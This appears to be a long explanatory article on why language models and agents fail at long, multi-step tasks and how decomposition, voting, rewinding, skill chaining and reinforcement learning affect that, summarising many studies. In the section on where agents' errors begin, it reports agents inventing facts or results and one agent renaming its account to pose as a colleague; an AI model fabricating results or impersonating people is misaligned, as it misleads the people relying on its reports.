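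Constant accuracy does not explain everything, though. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. It also managed about 100 correct moves in that puzzle but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. River Crossing also requires more search, which could also explain the gap. Self-conditioning disappeared in reasoning models, but that finding concerned mistakes in earlier turns, so it does not rule out a similar effect within one long chain of thought. On the puzzles it failed, Claude often fixated on an early wrong solution.

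Apple's results are good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures, but much weaker evidence that the models could not reason.

### Why longer sums are hard

Experiments with small models give a cleaner test of length generalisation than Apple's puzzles, because researchers choose the training lengths. In a common experiment, researchers train a Transformer to add numbers up to a certain length, then test it on longer ones. With ordinary formatting, accuracy is usually high up to the trained length and drops steeply beyond it.

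Part of the difficulty in adding longer numbers is lining up the digits. A Transformer receives a code for the position of each token, which it has to use to match units with units and tens with tens. If no number in training had more than 20 digits, training did not cover the positions and distances that a 30-digit number involves. A model also normally writes its answer from the left, rather than adding from the right as people do, so the first digit it writes can depend on a carry that runs through the entire sum, as in 4,999 + 5,001. If researchers reverse the digits, each new digit depends only on two input digits and a carry.

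In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a code for its place within its own number. During training they shifted these codes by random amounts, so that the model also trained on the high values that longer numbers need. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best models added 100-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. The same year, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues extended addition from 40 digits in training to 100 in testing by reversing the digits and giving each pair of corresponding digits a matching label, but found that success depended heavily on the random seed. Hattie Zhou and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a Transformer tends to learn a method that works at any length if a short program can express it in operations that suit the architecture, and a good format makes such a program possible.

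Running a program adds another problem, since each instruction may depend on the result of the one before. As with multi-hop questions, models need to write out intermediate steps when these chains are long, but doing so does not guarantee success either. In 2022, Cem Anil and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on worked solutions still did poorly on longer problems, whereas showing a large pretrained model a few worked solutions in its prompt helped greatly. The DataAlchemy models also wrote out their steps, but had learned to write a fixed number.

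### A theory of repeated steps

Liang and colleagues' November 2026 theory, which accounted for the English-to-German example, also covers longer tasks. As before, each step must be familiar from training, and the model's context must contain everything needed for that step. The theory also assumes that one model performs every step and always outputs its most probable token.

The bound on the final loss, mentioned earlier, comes from a short argument. If the model writes a wrong token, it must have given the right one a probability of at most one half. Under the usual logarithmic loss, this costs at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If a step has k tokens, a wrong step therefore has an average loss of at least 0.69/k, so a model with a low average loss can only rarely get a step wrong. For the model to reach the last step with a mistake behind it, some earlier step must have been the first to go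 wrong, and the chance of this is at most the sum of the chances for each step. If no loss can exceed B, then

final loss ≤ (B × k / ln 2) × (sum of the average losses on the steps).

Unlike the horizon formula, adding the error rates does not require errors to be independent. The two methods give similar results when errors are rare. At 99.9% accuracy per step over 100 steps, adding the error rates gives a failure rate of at most 10%, compared with 9.5% from the formula. The sum avoids the quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell found because only the final answer is scored, whereas they added up a penalty at every step.

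The theory also covers the error that comes from having only n training examples for each of T steps. Because one model learns from the examples for all the steps, this part of the bound grows with the square root of T/n. Going from 4 steps to 16 doubles it, whereas analysing each step separately would give a fourfold increase.

A longer task can easily break the assumption that each step is familiar. If an operation duplicates a string, for example, the later strings may be longer than any in training. The theory also does not cover reinforcement learning, and it offers no guarantee about what a model does after its first mistake.

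Liang and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on chains of five string operations, such as reversing, rotating or duplicating. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Training chains | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
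| 1 step | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

Writing out the steps and some training on chained steps both greatly improved accuracy, but accuracy per step fell on longer chains. The model trained on three-step chains got 99.3% of them right, which implies an error rate of about 0.2% per step. At that rate it would have solved 98% of the nine-step chains, but it solved 79%, which implies an error rate of about 2.5% per step.

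Accuracy also depended on what the written steps contained. In the full format, each step repeated the current string and listed the operations still to do. In tests where one operation had appeared in training only by itself, leaving out this information cut average accuracy on seven-step chains from 85% to 68%. It made little difference on three-step chains, where there is less to keep track of.

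### Where agents' errors begin

An agent can take many actions on a short task, for example by failing at the same step eight times. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, therefore measure length by the fewest actions that would complete the task. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and robots, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents. As the tasks grew longer, a larger share of failures came from bad plans and from forgetting earlier information or constraints. Sinha's task requires no planning, so it leaves out one of the main sources of failure in real work.

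Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the point at which errors entered 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median entry point was 18% of the way through the run. The most common origin was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by an invented fact or result (26%). In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven. When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

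An example in the paper, from a different collection, shows how this happens. An agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner in the company chat, then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply.

No response in the 95 runs fully removed an error, but all of these runs had failed, so they cannot show how often agents recover. Claude also did the classification, and the researchers have not yet checked it against human judgements.

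### How recovery changes the arithmetic

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and undoes a fraction r of those mistakes before they do any harm. Then (1 − r) × 1% of steps make the task fail. If the agent catches half its mistakes, its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) rises from 69 steps to 138. If it catches 90%, the horizon is 693 steps, the same as for an agent that is ten times more accurate but never corrects itself. Checking can therefore be as valuable as accuracy, provided the checks introduce few new mistakes. One way to catch errors is to vote over several attempts at each small step.

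Saved checkpoints help even more if the agent can test its work. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If it saves its work every ten steps, tests each block perfectly and repeats any block that fails, it passes a block about 90% of the time and needs only about 1,106 steps on average to finish the task. This assumes that each attempt is independent, but an agent that still holds the same false belief may repeat its mistake. In 56 of the 95 failed runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so returning to an earlier state would have repeated the fault.

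*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by letting a stuck agent return to an earlier point with a summary of what went wrong. The software saves the agent's context and files before every decision, and the agent chooses which point to restore. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62% of the time when it could only carry on from its current state and 88% with rewinding. The researchers also restarted 50 runs from the point where an agent had become stuck. Carrying on rescued 8% of them and rewinding rescued 30%.

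Removing any part of the method lowered success. Success fell to 51% without the note and to 66% when the old context stayed in place, as one would expect if agents condition on their own mistakes. It fell to 44% when the software restored the context but not the files. This was worse than no rewinding at all, presumably because the agent's record no longer matched the files.

The test conditions favoured rewinding. A program reported each failed submission and the requirement the agent had missed, and the researchers designed tasks in which ordinary tools often cannot undo a mistake. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 79% to 83%. The software restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It cannot unsend an email or reverse a payment, so after such mistakes the agent has to continue from the resulting situation.

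## What dividing a task into subtasks solves and what it does not

Saving work in small blocks limits the damage from a mistake. The more ambitious hope behind decomposition is to turn a hard, unfamiliar task into a set of easy, familiar ones. Even if the whole task is unlike anything in a system's training data, its parts may be ordinary. A travel assistant that has never moved a company retreat to another city has probably looked up hotels, compared flights and drafted emails many times.

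Suppose a flood closes the venue two weeks before a thirty-person retreat, and the assistant has to move the retreat. Even if the assistant divides the task into subtasks, it may still have to generalise at four points.

One problem that remains is choosing the subtasks, which is a different skill from carrying them out. The assistant has to write its own list, and a list that looks sensible may leave out something important, such as cancelling the old hotel before the refund deadline.

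Some subtasks may also be new. The assistant may have no experience of claiming on event insurance, and treating the claim as a separate subtask does not make it more familiar.

Earlier subtasks also change the inputs to later ones. If the new hotel has only twenty free rooms, the assistant has to put ten guests elsewhere. Its usual procedure for booking an airport coach is designed for one destination, but now there are two.

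Finally, the assistant has to combine the results. Thirty flights may each suit their passenger but land over eleven hours, so that no single coach can meet them all. Each flight search needed information about the coach and the other twenty-nine flights.

### Ngo's objections to separate services

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, raised several of these problems against Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of specialised services. Ngo's main example was writing the essay itself, which meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations, reading and broad background knowledge, and it changed as Ngo wrote. Ngo could not see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote the essay. A summary might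 not be enough, because nobody can tell in advance which detail a later paragraph will need.

Ngo accepted that an advanced system might consist of modules, as the brain consists of lobes, but thought it would be a mistake to require that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules connect. Systems whose parts were trained together were already outperforming systems with human-designed stages.

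Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient, especially if the merged system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do. Even with a good set of modules, combining them for a new task would require a broad understanding of the world, so much of the difficulty would move to whatever combined them. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that this combining system could also consist of limited services. They would then disagree about how well such an arrangement could compete with a unified system.

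The point about shared faculties has held up well, since most of today's services are versions of general models. But when several such models work together, each still has only the text it receives, so the problem of passing on an overall impression remains.

### Dividing again until the pieces are familiar

If a subtask is still too hard, it can be divided again. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) builds a training method called iterated amplification on this idea. The method is meant to train AI systems for tasks that people can neither do well nor judge reliably. One of the paper's examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where it could take ten years to find out which choice was right.

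In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by asking several copies of the current model subquestions and combining their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so it learns only from questions that the person can answer unaided. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. To compare designs for a transit system, the person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness leads to questions about particular routes and groups of passengers, which can be divided further.

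The division can be inefficient, because the model has something to learn from as long as a person with ten copies of it does even slightly better than one copy alone. Once trained, the model answers the original question directly, without dividing it, and may consider the problem as a whole. This partly answers Ngo, who thought the objection probably applied to iterated amplification too, though less strongly, because the method allows many layers of division that people could not follow before it reaches subtasks they can do.

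Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. The method splits a question about 40 applications into two questions about 20, with the second starting from the answer to the first. Halving the number of applications five or six times reduces any of these questions to a single application.

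The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that divided the problems, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Teaching a system to divide a problem can therefore take far fewer examples than teaching it the solutions.

The researchers acknowledge that these experiments avoided the two hardest parts of the problem. They wrote a program to do the dividing, so the results do not show whether people can divide real tasks. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing among them. Repeated division therefore still depends on the training distribution, which has to cover the subquestions as well as the questions that people care about. It helps most when many different tasks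 lead to the same subquestions, but somebody has to foresee those subquestions.

Each new layer also adds places where errors can occur. If every task splits into three and the division goes five layers deep, there are 243 subtasks at the bottom and 121 steps that each combine three answers. If each subtask and each combining step is right 99% of the time, independently, the chance that all of them are right is 2.6%. A practical system would therefore have to catch errors or tolerate some of them.

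### Experiments with human judges

Factored cognition is the idea that many people can solve a complex problem together even if each sees only a small part of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested a simple version with people and no AI. Staff read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote one claim about each, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. About half the claims were true. The staff then built an argument for each claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and someone else added quotations that counted against it.

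The participants, who had not read the reviews, each judged one step of an argument. One might see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely the subclaim was to be true. Ought combined the estimates for each step and accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| What the participants judged | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 28 of 51 (55%) |
| The claim with quotations | 33 of 51 (65%) |
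| Separate steps, with subclaims and quotations | 34 of 49 (69%) |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the arguments helped. But adding subclaims to the quotations made almost no difference. Ought also chose the rules for combining estimates after seeing the data, and separately for each row of the table. Three other rules gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. Participants often disagreed about the same step, so the results depended heavily on the choice of rule.

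Some mistakes happened because a quotation meant something different out of context. One claim falsely said that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them had finished college, but no quotation of about 200 characters could have corrected the impression. In other reviews, a whole paragraph conveyed an opinion that no single sentence stated. Ngo had described this problem, and here it arose even in a text of only about 5,000 characters.

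Many steps were also still too complicated for the participants. Ought expected larger arguments with simpler steps to help with both this problem and the scattered evidence. That seems plausible for the complicated steps but less so for the scattered evidence, because the people at the bottom would still be reading extracts. The experiment was small. Staff members who had read the reviews also chose claims that suited two layers of argument, so it tested whether people could check a division someone else had made, which is easier than finding one.

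### How one robot skill can spoil the next

Robotics gives the clearest evidence that earlier subtasks can create unfamiliar inputs. Engineers often train a robot on separate skills and then run them in sequence, which they call skill chaining. A skill may work well from the starting positions in its training data but fail from where the previous skill leaves the robot or the objects around it.

Lee, Lim and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021), using a simulated robot arm that assembled a table and a chair. Each assembly had four subtasks, such as attaching a leg. The arm first practised each subtask separately, with the parts within 2 centimetres and 3 degrees of their standard positions. But in a full assembly, it might push other parts well outside that range while attaching the first one.

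The existing remedy was to train each skill further on the situations in which the previous skill ended. But a skill that can start from more situations also tends to end in more situations, so the range that each skill must handle grows along the chain. On the chair, this method usually completed the first three subtasks but never the whole assembly.

Lee and colleagues also trained each skill to finish in a state that suited the next one. They trained a classifier to tell apart the states from which the next skill had succeeded and the states in which the current skill ended. The current skill then earned extra reward for ending in states that the classifier classed as good starting points. Success rose from 0% to 56% on the chair and from 59% to 87% on the table. The researchers had supplied the division into subtasks, and the simulator signalled to the robot when each one was complete.

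Newer robot models have the same weakness. *Long-VLA (2025)* reports that models that control robots using camera images and written instructions did worse on a subtask when it followed other subtasks than when it started from a familiar state.

In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) investigated what causes the failures. They used chains of three simulated kitchen skills, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting the bowl in a cabinet. On the ten chains with the worst results, 88.5% of attempts completed the first skill, 34.3% completed the first two and 7.6% completed all three. When tested separately, these skills succeeded 79% of the time on average.

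Returning only the robot's arm to its normal position made little difference. The main causes were open drawers and other objects that earlier skills had moved, even though the object the robot needed next was usually in its normal place. The researchers therefore trained a separate skill to put the drawers back and trained the original skills further on imperfectly restored scenes.

| Response when a skill stalls | Chains completed |
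|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Return the arm to its starting position and retry | 12.9% |
| Restore the scene with the learned skill and retry | 26.5% |
| Have the simulator restore the scene perfectly and retry | 51.8% |

Three skills that each worked 79% of the time, independently, would complete 49% of chains. Perfect restoration therefore raised completion to roughly the rate expected from the separate skills, although the restored runs also had extra attempts. These were the hardest chains, chosen because the robot completed at most 30% of them without help. Across all twenty chains, the completion rate was 28.6% without help and 60% with perfect restoration.

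Undoing what an earlier subtask did is sometimes a mistake. If the next skill needs an open drawer, closing it undoes necessary work. On one chain, the learned restoration skill lowered the success rate from 32% to 21%. The system has to work out which effects of a subtask are useful and which are accidental, and this depends on what comes next.

Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026), in *Don't Drop the BATON*, gave this job to a language model that planned the work and called on a separate robot model to handle objects. Before each subtask, the language model checked that the scene was ready and corrected anything the previous subtask had disturbed, such as the angle of the gripper. It also took later subtasks into account, for instance by choosing a way to open a drawer that left the handle within reach if the robot would have to close it later.

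Xu and colleagues' system practised subtasks separately and then practised the transitions between them. If each stage of a six-stage task takes five attempts on average to get right, solving it by attempting the whole task each time takes about 5⁶, or 15,625, attempts. Practising the stages one at a time takes about 30, plus some for the transitions. On 26 simulated household tasks, their system achieved 63.5% success, compared with 23.1% for one with the same components and amount of practice that practised whole tasks. On two tasks with a real robot, the figures were 47.5% and 27.5%. Both systems began with skills that closely resembled the subtasks, so most of what was new was how the subtasks fitted together.

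### Why retrying may not help

A few unfamiliar inputs can greatly reduce how often a system completes a task with many steps. If a system succeeds at each of ten subtasks 95% of the time and failures are independent, it completes the whole task 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time.

Now suppose that one input in ten is unfamiliar, perhaps because of what an earlier subtask did, and that the system succeeds on only half of those. Its success rate on a subtask is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, and it completes the whole task 37% of the time. Unfamiliar inputs make up a tenth of the total but account for slightly more than half of the failed subtasks.

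Suppose the system can detect every failure and try the subtask once more. How much this helps depends on why the first attempt failed.

| What happens after a failure | Success per subtask | Success on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 90.5% | 37% |
| The retry has a 90.5% chance, whatever caused the failure | 99.1% | 91% |
| The input stays the same, but each attempt is independent | 97.3% | 76% |
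| The input stays the same, and failures on unfamiliar inputs always repeat | 94.8% | 58% |
| The system makes the input familiar before retrying | 99.5% | 95% |

The 91% figure comes from treating all failures as independent. It is too optimistic because a failure is evidence that the input was unfamiliar, and a second attempt normally faces the same input. If failures caused by unfamiliar inputs recur on every retry, retrying corrects only the ordinary slips, and the result is 58%.

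Wagh and colleagues found this kind of repeated failure when they let a robot try a skill eight times and keep the best attempt. From a normal scene, a single attempt succeeded 35% of the time, and at least one of the eight always succeeded. From a scene that earlier skills had disturbed, all eight failed. Changing the input was more useful than trying again, which is consistent with the last row of the table, though real restoration is much less reliable than assumed in the calculation.

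### Where division has worked

Language models have done very well at tasks split into subtasks when researchers already knew a good way to divide them. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google solved SCAN in 2022 with least-to-most prompting, in which the model first lists simpler versions of a problem and then solves them in order, using each answer in the next. For "look around right thrice", for example, the model would work out "look right", then "look around right", then the whole command.

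The model saw 14 worked examples of translating commands into actions and eight that showed how to divide the commands. It succeeded even on commands longer than those in the examples, whereas with ordinary step-by-step prompting it solved only 16% of them. However, the researchers wrote the examples for a language with a small, fixed grammar, and the examples covered all of its rules. They also found that examples of how to divide problems did not carry over well between subjects. Showing a model how to divide mathematics problems did not teach it to divide a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

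*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest successful chain. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and asked for only one move per request. Each prompt gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

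For every move, the system collected several answers and accepted the first one to lead every other answer by k votes. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that the answers are independent and, as a worst case, that all wrong answers agree. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. This holds for every such pair, so

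chance of accepting the right answer = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Without voting, a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves has practically no chance of completing a million moves. If a move is accepted only once it leads by three votes, as in the actual run, the chance of accepting a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the puzzle is 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

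Small subtasks are essential because two long answers rarely match exactly. If the model is 99% accurate per move, asking for 100 moves at a time roughly doubles the expected cost of a reliable solution, and asking for 1,000 at a time multiplies it by more than 10,000.

Voting lowers accuracy if the model is usually wrong. If it is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of accepting the right answer to 23%. Voting also helps less when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found more steps where the first two votes were wrong than independent errors would produce, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong.

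The Tower of Hanoi also avoids all four difficulties with moving the retreat. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves. Every subtask is of the same kind, and each move leaves another ordinary position of the disks. The results only have to be put in order, because the model needs nothing beyond the current position, the strategy and the previous move. MAKER therefore shows that a system can carry out a known procedure for an enormous number of steps, but it provides almost no evidence that a system can find the right procedure.

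Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and ask whether some important problems cannot be divided this way, or whether finding the division would take too much computing. In preliminary experiments, some agents proposed ways to divide a problem and others voted on the proposals. The results were promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, which people have known how to divide well for centuries.

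### One agent or a team

On more realistic work, the success of a team of agents depends heavily on how separable the subtasks are. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using standardised tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could investigate different parts of a question at the same time, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step changes the materials available for the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

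Anthropic had reported an equally large gain in June 2025. A research system in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. Research suits a team of agents because each can read different sources. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. A large part of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens. Anthropic also advised against using teams for tasks in which every agent needs the same context.

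Walden Yan of Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, illustrated that problem the same month with a hypothetical system that has to copy the game *Flappy Bird*. The system asks one agent to build the background and another to build the bird. The first produces something that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, and the second produces a bird that doesn't match that background or move properly. A third agent then has to combine them. The first two agents made choices that their instructions left open, and neither could see the other's choices. Yan recommended giving agents the full record of earlier work or using a single agent.

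A full record becomes long and preserves old mistakes. As a compromise, the agents in *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) share a short list of checked facts. A manager chooses one subtask at a time and states how to tell when it is complete. An executor carries it out, starting with an empty conversation and only the information it needs. An auditor then inspects the actual files, programs or screen without changing them, and does not count the executor's claim to have finished as evidence. The manager uses the auditor's report to update the list and choose the next subtask.

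The manager chooses each subtask after seeing the result of the last one, so it doesn't need to work out all the subtasks at the start. It can also keep track of effects that matter later. In one test, an agent had to repair a spreadsheet and provide evidence of its condition before and after. A single agent changed the spreadsheet before recording all the original errors. The manager kept the missing evidence on its list and had an executor collect it before the repair, which raised the score from 0.45 to 0.87.

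Ma and colleagues compared this arrangement with one continuous session, both using the model Qwen 3.7-Plus and the coding tool Claude Code. The success rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which combines work in graphical applications with typed commands, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The arrangement used 2.3 times as many tokens as the single session on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so extra computing cannot explain all of the gain. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the audits, because the single session also lacked the fresh conversations and the separate manager.

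A third result, a rise from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work, is weaker evidence. The 2.8% baseline is from the test's official results for an agent that took one action at a time, whereas the team could use both the screen and typed commands.

A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, Qwen averaged 0.73 with the team, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.68 in a single session and 0.81 with the team. Chen and colleagues count separating the model's contribution from the harness's on long tasks among the field's most important open measurement problems.

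The gains were largest when agents had to keep track of many related changes. They were smaller, and sometimes negative, on short analytical tasks whose main difficulty was a single step, such as solving a mathematical problem or designing an algorithm. Ma and colleagues point out that an audit can detect a wrong result and prompt another attempt, but cannot supply an ability the model lacks. If the travel assistant cannot work out what an insurance policy covers, the auditor can only keep rejecting its answer.

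## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks

When a model lacks an ability, developers usually train it further, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Both usually improve performance on the kinds of task used in training. How much they improve performance on other tasks depends partly on the method, but in most experiments so far it has depended more on which training tasks and examples the developers chose.

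### What each method rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, a person or a stronger model supplies a solution to each problem. Training then makes each token of that solution more probable, given the tokens before it. If a travel assistant's training examples always book the flight before the hotel, training reinforces that order as much as the right dates.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each problem and a grader scores them. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation, which subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. The algorithm then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less probable. An itinerary that meets the request earns the same reward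 whatever the order of its parts.

The two methods also differ in how strongly they push the model towards a solution it would rarely write. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to problem x, and R(y) the reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman set out in *Select and Improve* (2026), supervised fine-tuning maximises log π(y* | x), where y* is the example solution. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over all possible responses, Σ π(y | x) × R(y).

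Each response has a direction of change in the model's parameters that makes it more probable. Reinforcement learning adds up these directions, weighting each by the response's probability times its reward, π(y | x) × R(y), so a correct solution that the model hardly ever writes has hardly any influence. Supervised fine-tuning moves towards the target response y* at full strength, however improbable it was. It can therefore teach a method that the model would never have tried, but it can also change the model's behaviour greatly just to copy irrelevant details. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that models forgot more of their old abilities the further training moved their responses from the original ones, and that reinforcement learning tended to move them less.

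Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, analyse when reinforcement learning strengthens a useful choice, such as carrying an earlier result forward to a later step. Suppose that a share e of the model's attempts include this choice, and that attempts succeed with probability a if they include it and b if they do not. Its share among successful attempts is then higher than e by

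e(1 − e)(a − b) / (ea + (1 − e)b).

If 5% of attempts include the choice, and it raises the success rate from 10% to 60%, it appears in 24% of the successes. Rewarding success therefore makes the choice more common. If the model never makes the choice, there is nothing to strengthen. Kong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning play different roles. Example solutions supply the skills and the ways of connecting them, but often in the same few arrangements, so a model cannot learn from them which parts belong together. The varied attempts in reinforcement learning can separate these parts.

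### Practising skills together or apart

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 functions that transform strings of text and have meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function did, then trained it on combinations of some of the functions without showing it the definitions. They tested it on combinations of the others.

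Reinforcement learning on single functions gave about 90% accuracy on single functions, but less than 25% on pairs and almost zero on longer chains. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on new pairs, from 5% to about 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four.

The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates solutions and then trains on the correct ones. Trained on the same pairs, the model reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. Rejection fine-tuning also learns from the model's own attempts, so that alone cannot explain why reinforcement learning succeeded. Unlike reinforcement learning, it does not penalise failed attempts, and it collects new attempts only between rounds of training.

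Accuracy still fell as chains got longer. If errors were independent, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per function and 51% on chains of three, but the model scored little more than half of that 51%.

In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning clearly helped Qwen models solve harder mathematics problems of a familiar kind, but had only a limited effect on problems that combined separately learned skills. They built 40 problem generators to train the models on separate skills and test them on problems that required both. For example, a model might be trained to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Yuan and colleagues attribute the limited effect on combined problems to the training data, which gave the models no incentive to combine skills.

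Kong and colleagues' results support that explanation. After supervised fine-tuning on three-step string problems, their model solved 4.8% of new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single-step problems raised this to 14.8%, while the same number of rounds of reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%. In another experiment, they removed a third of the skills from reinforcement learning. Adding these skills back one at a time barely improved accuracy on longer chains, but adding back combinations that used them recovered much of the lost accuracy.

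Models trained by He and colleagues failed at branching calculations after practising only the separate operations. The researchers explain that a low error rate on single steps doesn't guarantee success on whole tasks, because the steps a model gets wrong may be more common in real tasks than in training. Suppose a model always gets one kind of step wrong, but that kind makes up only 1% of its single-step training examples, so its training error rate is 1%. If a fifth of the steps in real ten-step tasks are of that kind, the model will fail about 89% of the tasks. It is safer to infer single-step accuracy from success on whole tasks. If a wrong first step always ruins the task, a model that completes 95% of such tasks can get the first step wrong at most 5% of the time.

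Reinforcement learning on combinations also needs a model that already solves some of them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to chains of four string functions never reached 3% accuracy, because correct attempts were too rare to learn from. Starting instead with supervised fine-tuning on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, which was most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with at most half as much training text as the direct attempt.

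The choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. When Kong and colleagues left four skills out of supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on new three-step combinations after reinforcement learning was 36% instead of 55%, even though reinforcement learning covered every skill. Their models generalised best when the two stages used entirely different combinations, and worst when reinforcement learning only repeated combinations from fine-tuning. All these figures come from string puzzles, so they are a better guide to arranging training than to the size of the gains on other tasks.

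### Countdown and the shape of a solution

A longer problem often requires a new arrangement of skills as well as more steps, so success on it can be hard to interpret. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated these two factors in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines several numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

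Random generation, the usual way of making these puzzles, produces far too many simple sums because A + B + C + D can be written in 120 equivalent ways, but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. Park and colleagues therefore chose the form of the solution first, then found numbers to fit, so that every form was about equally common. They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers.

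The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, at 75% and 45%. These scores are generous because a player normally gets one attempt. The smallest model produced most kinds of five-number solution at least once long before it could produce them reliably.

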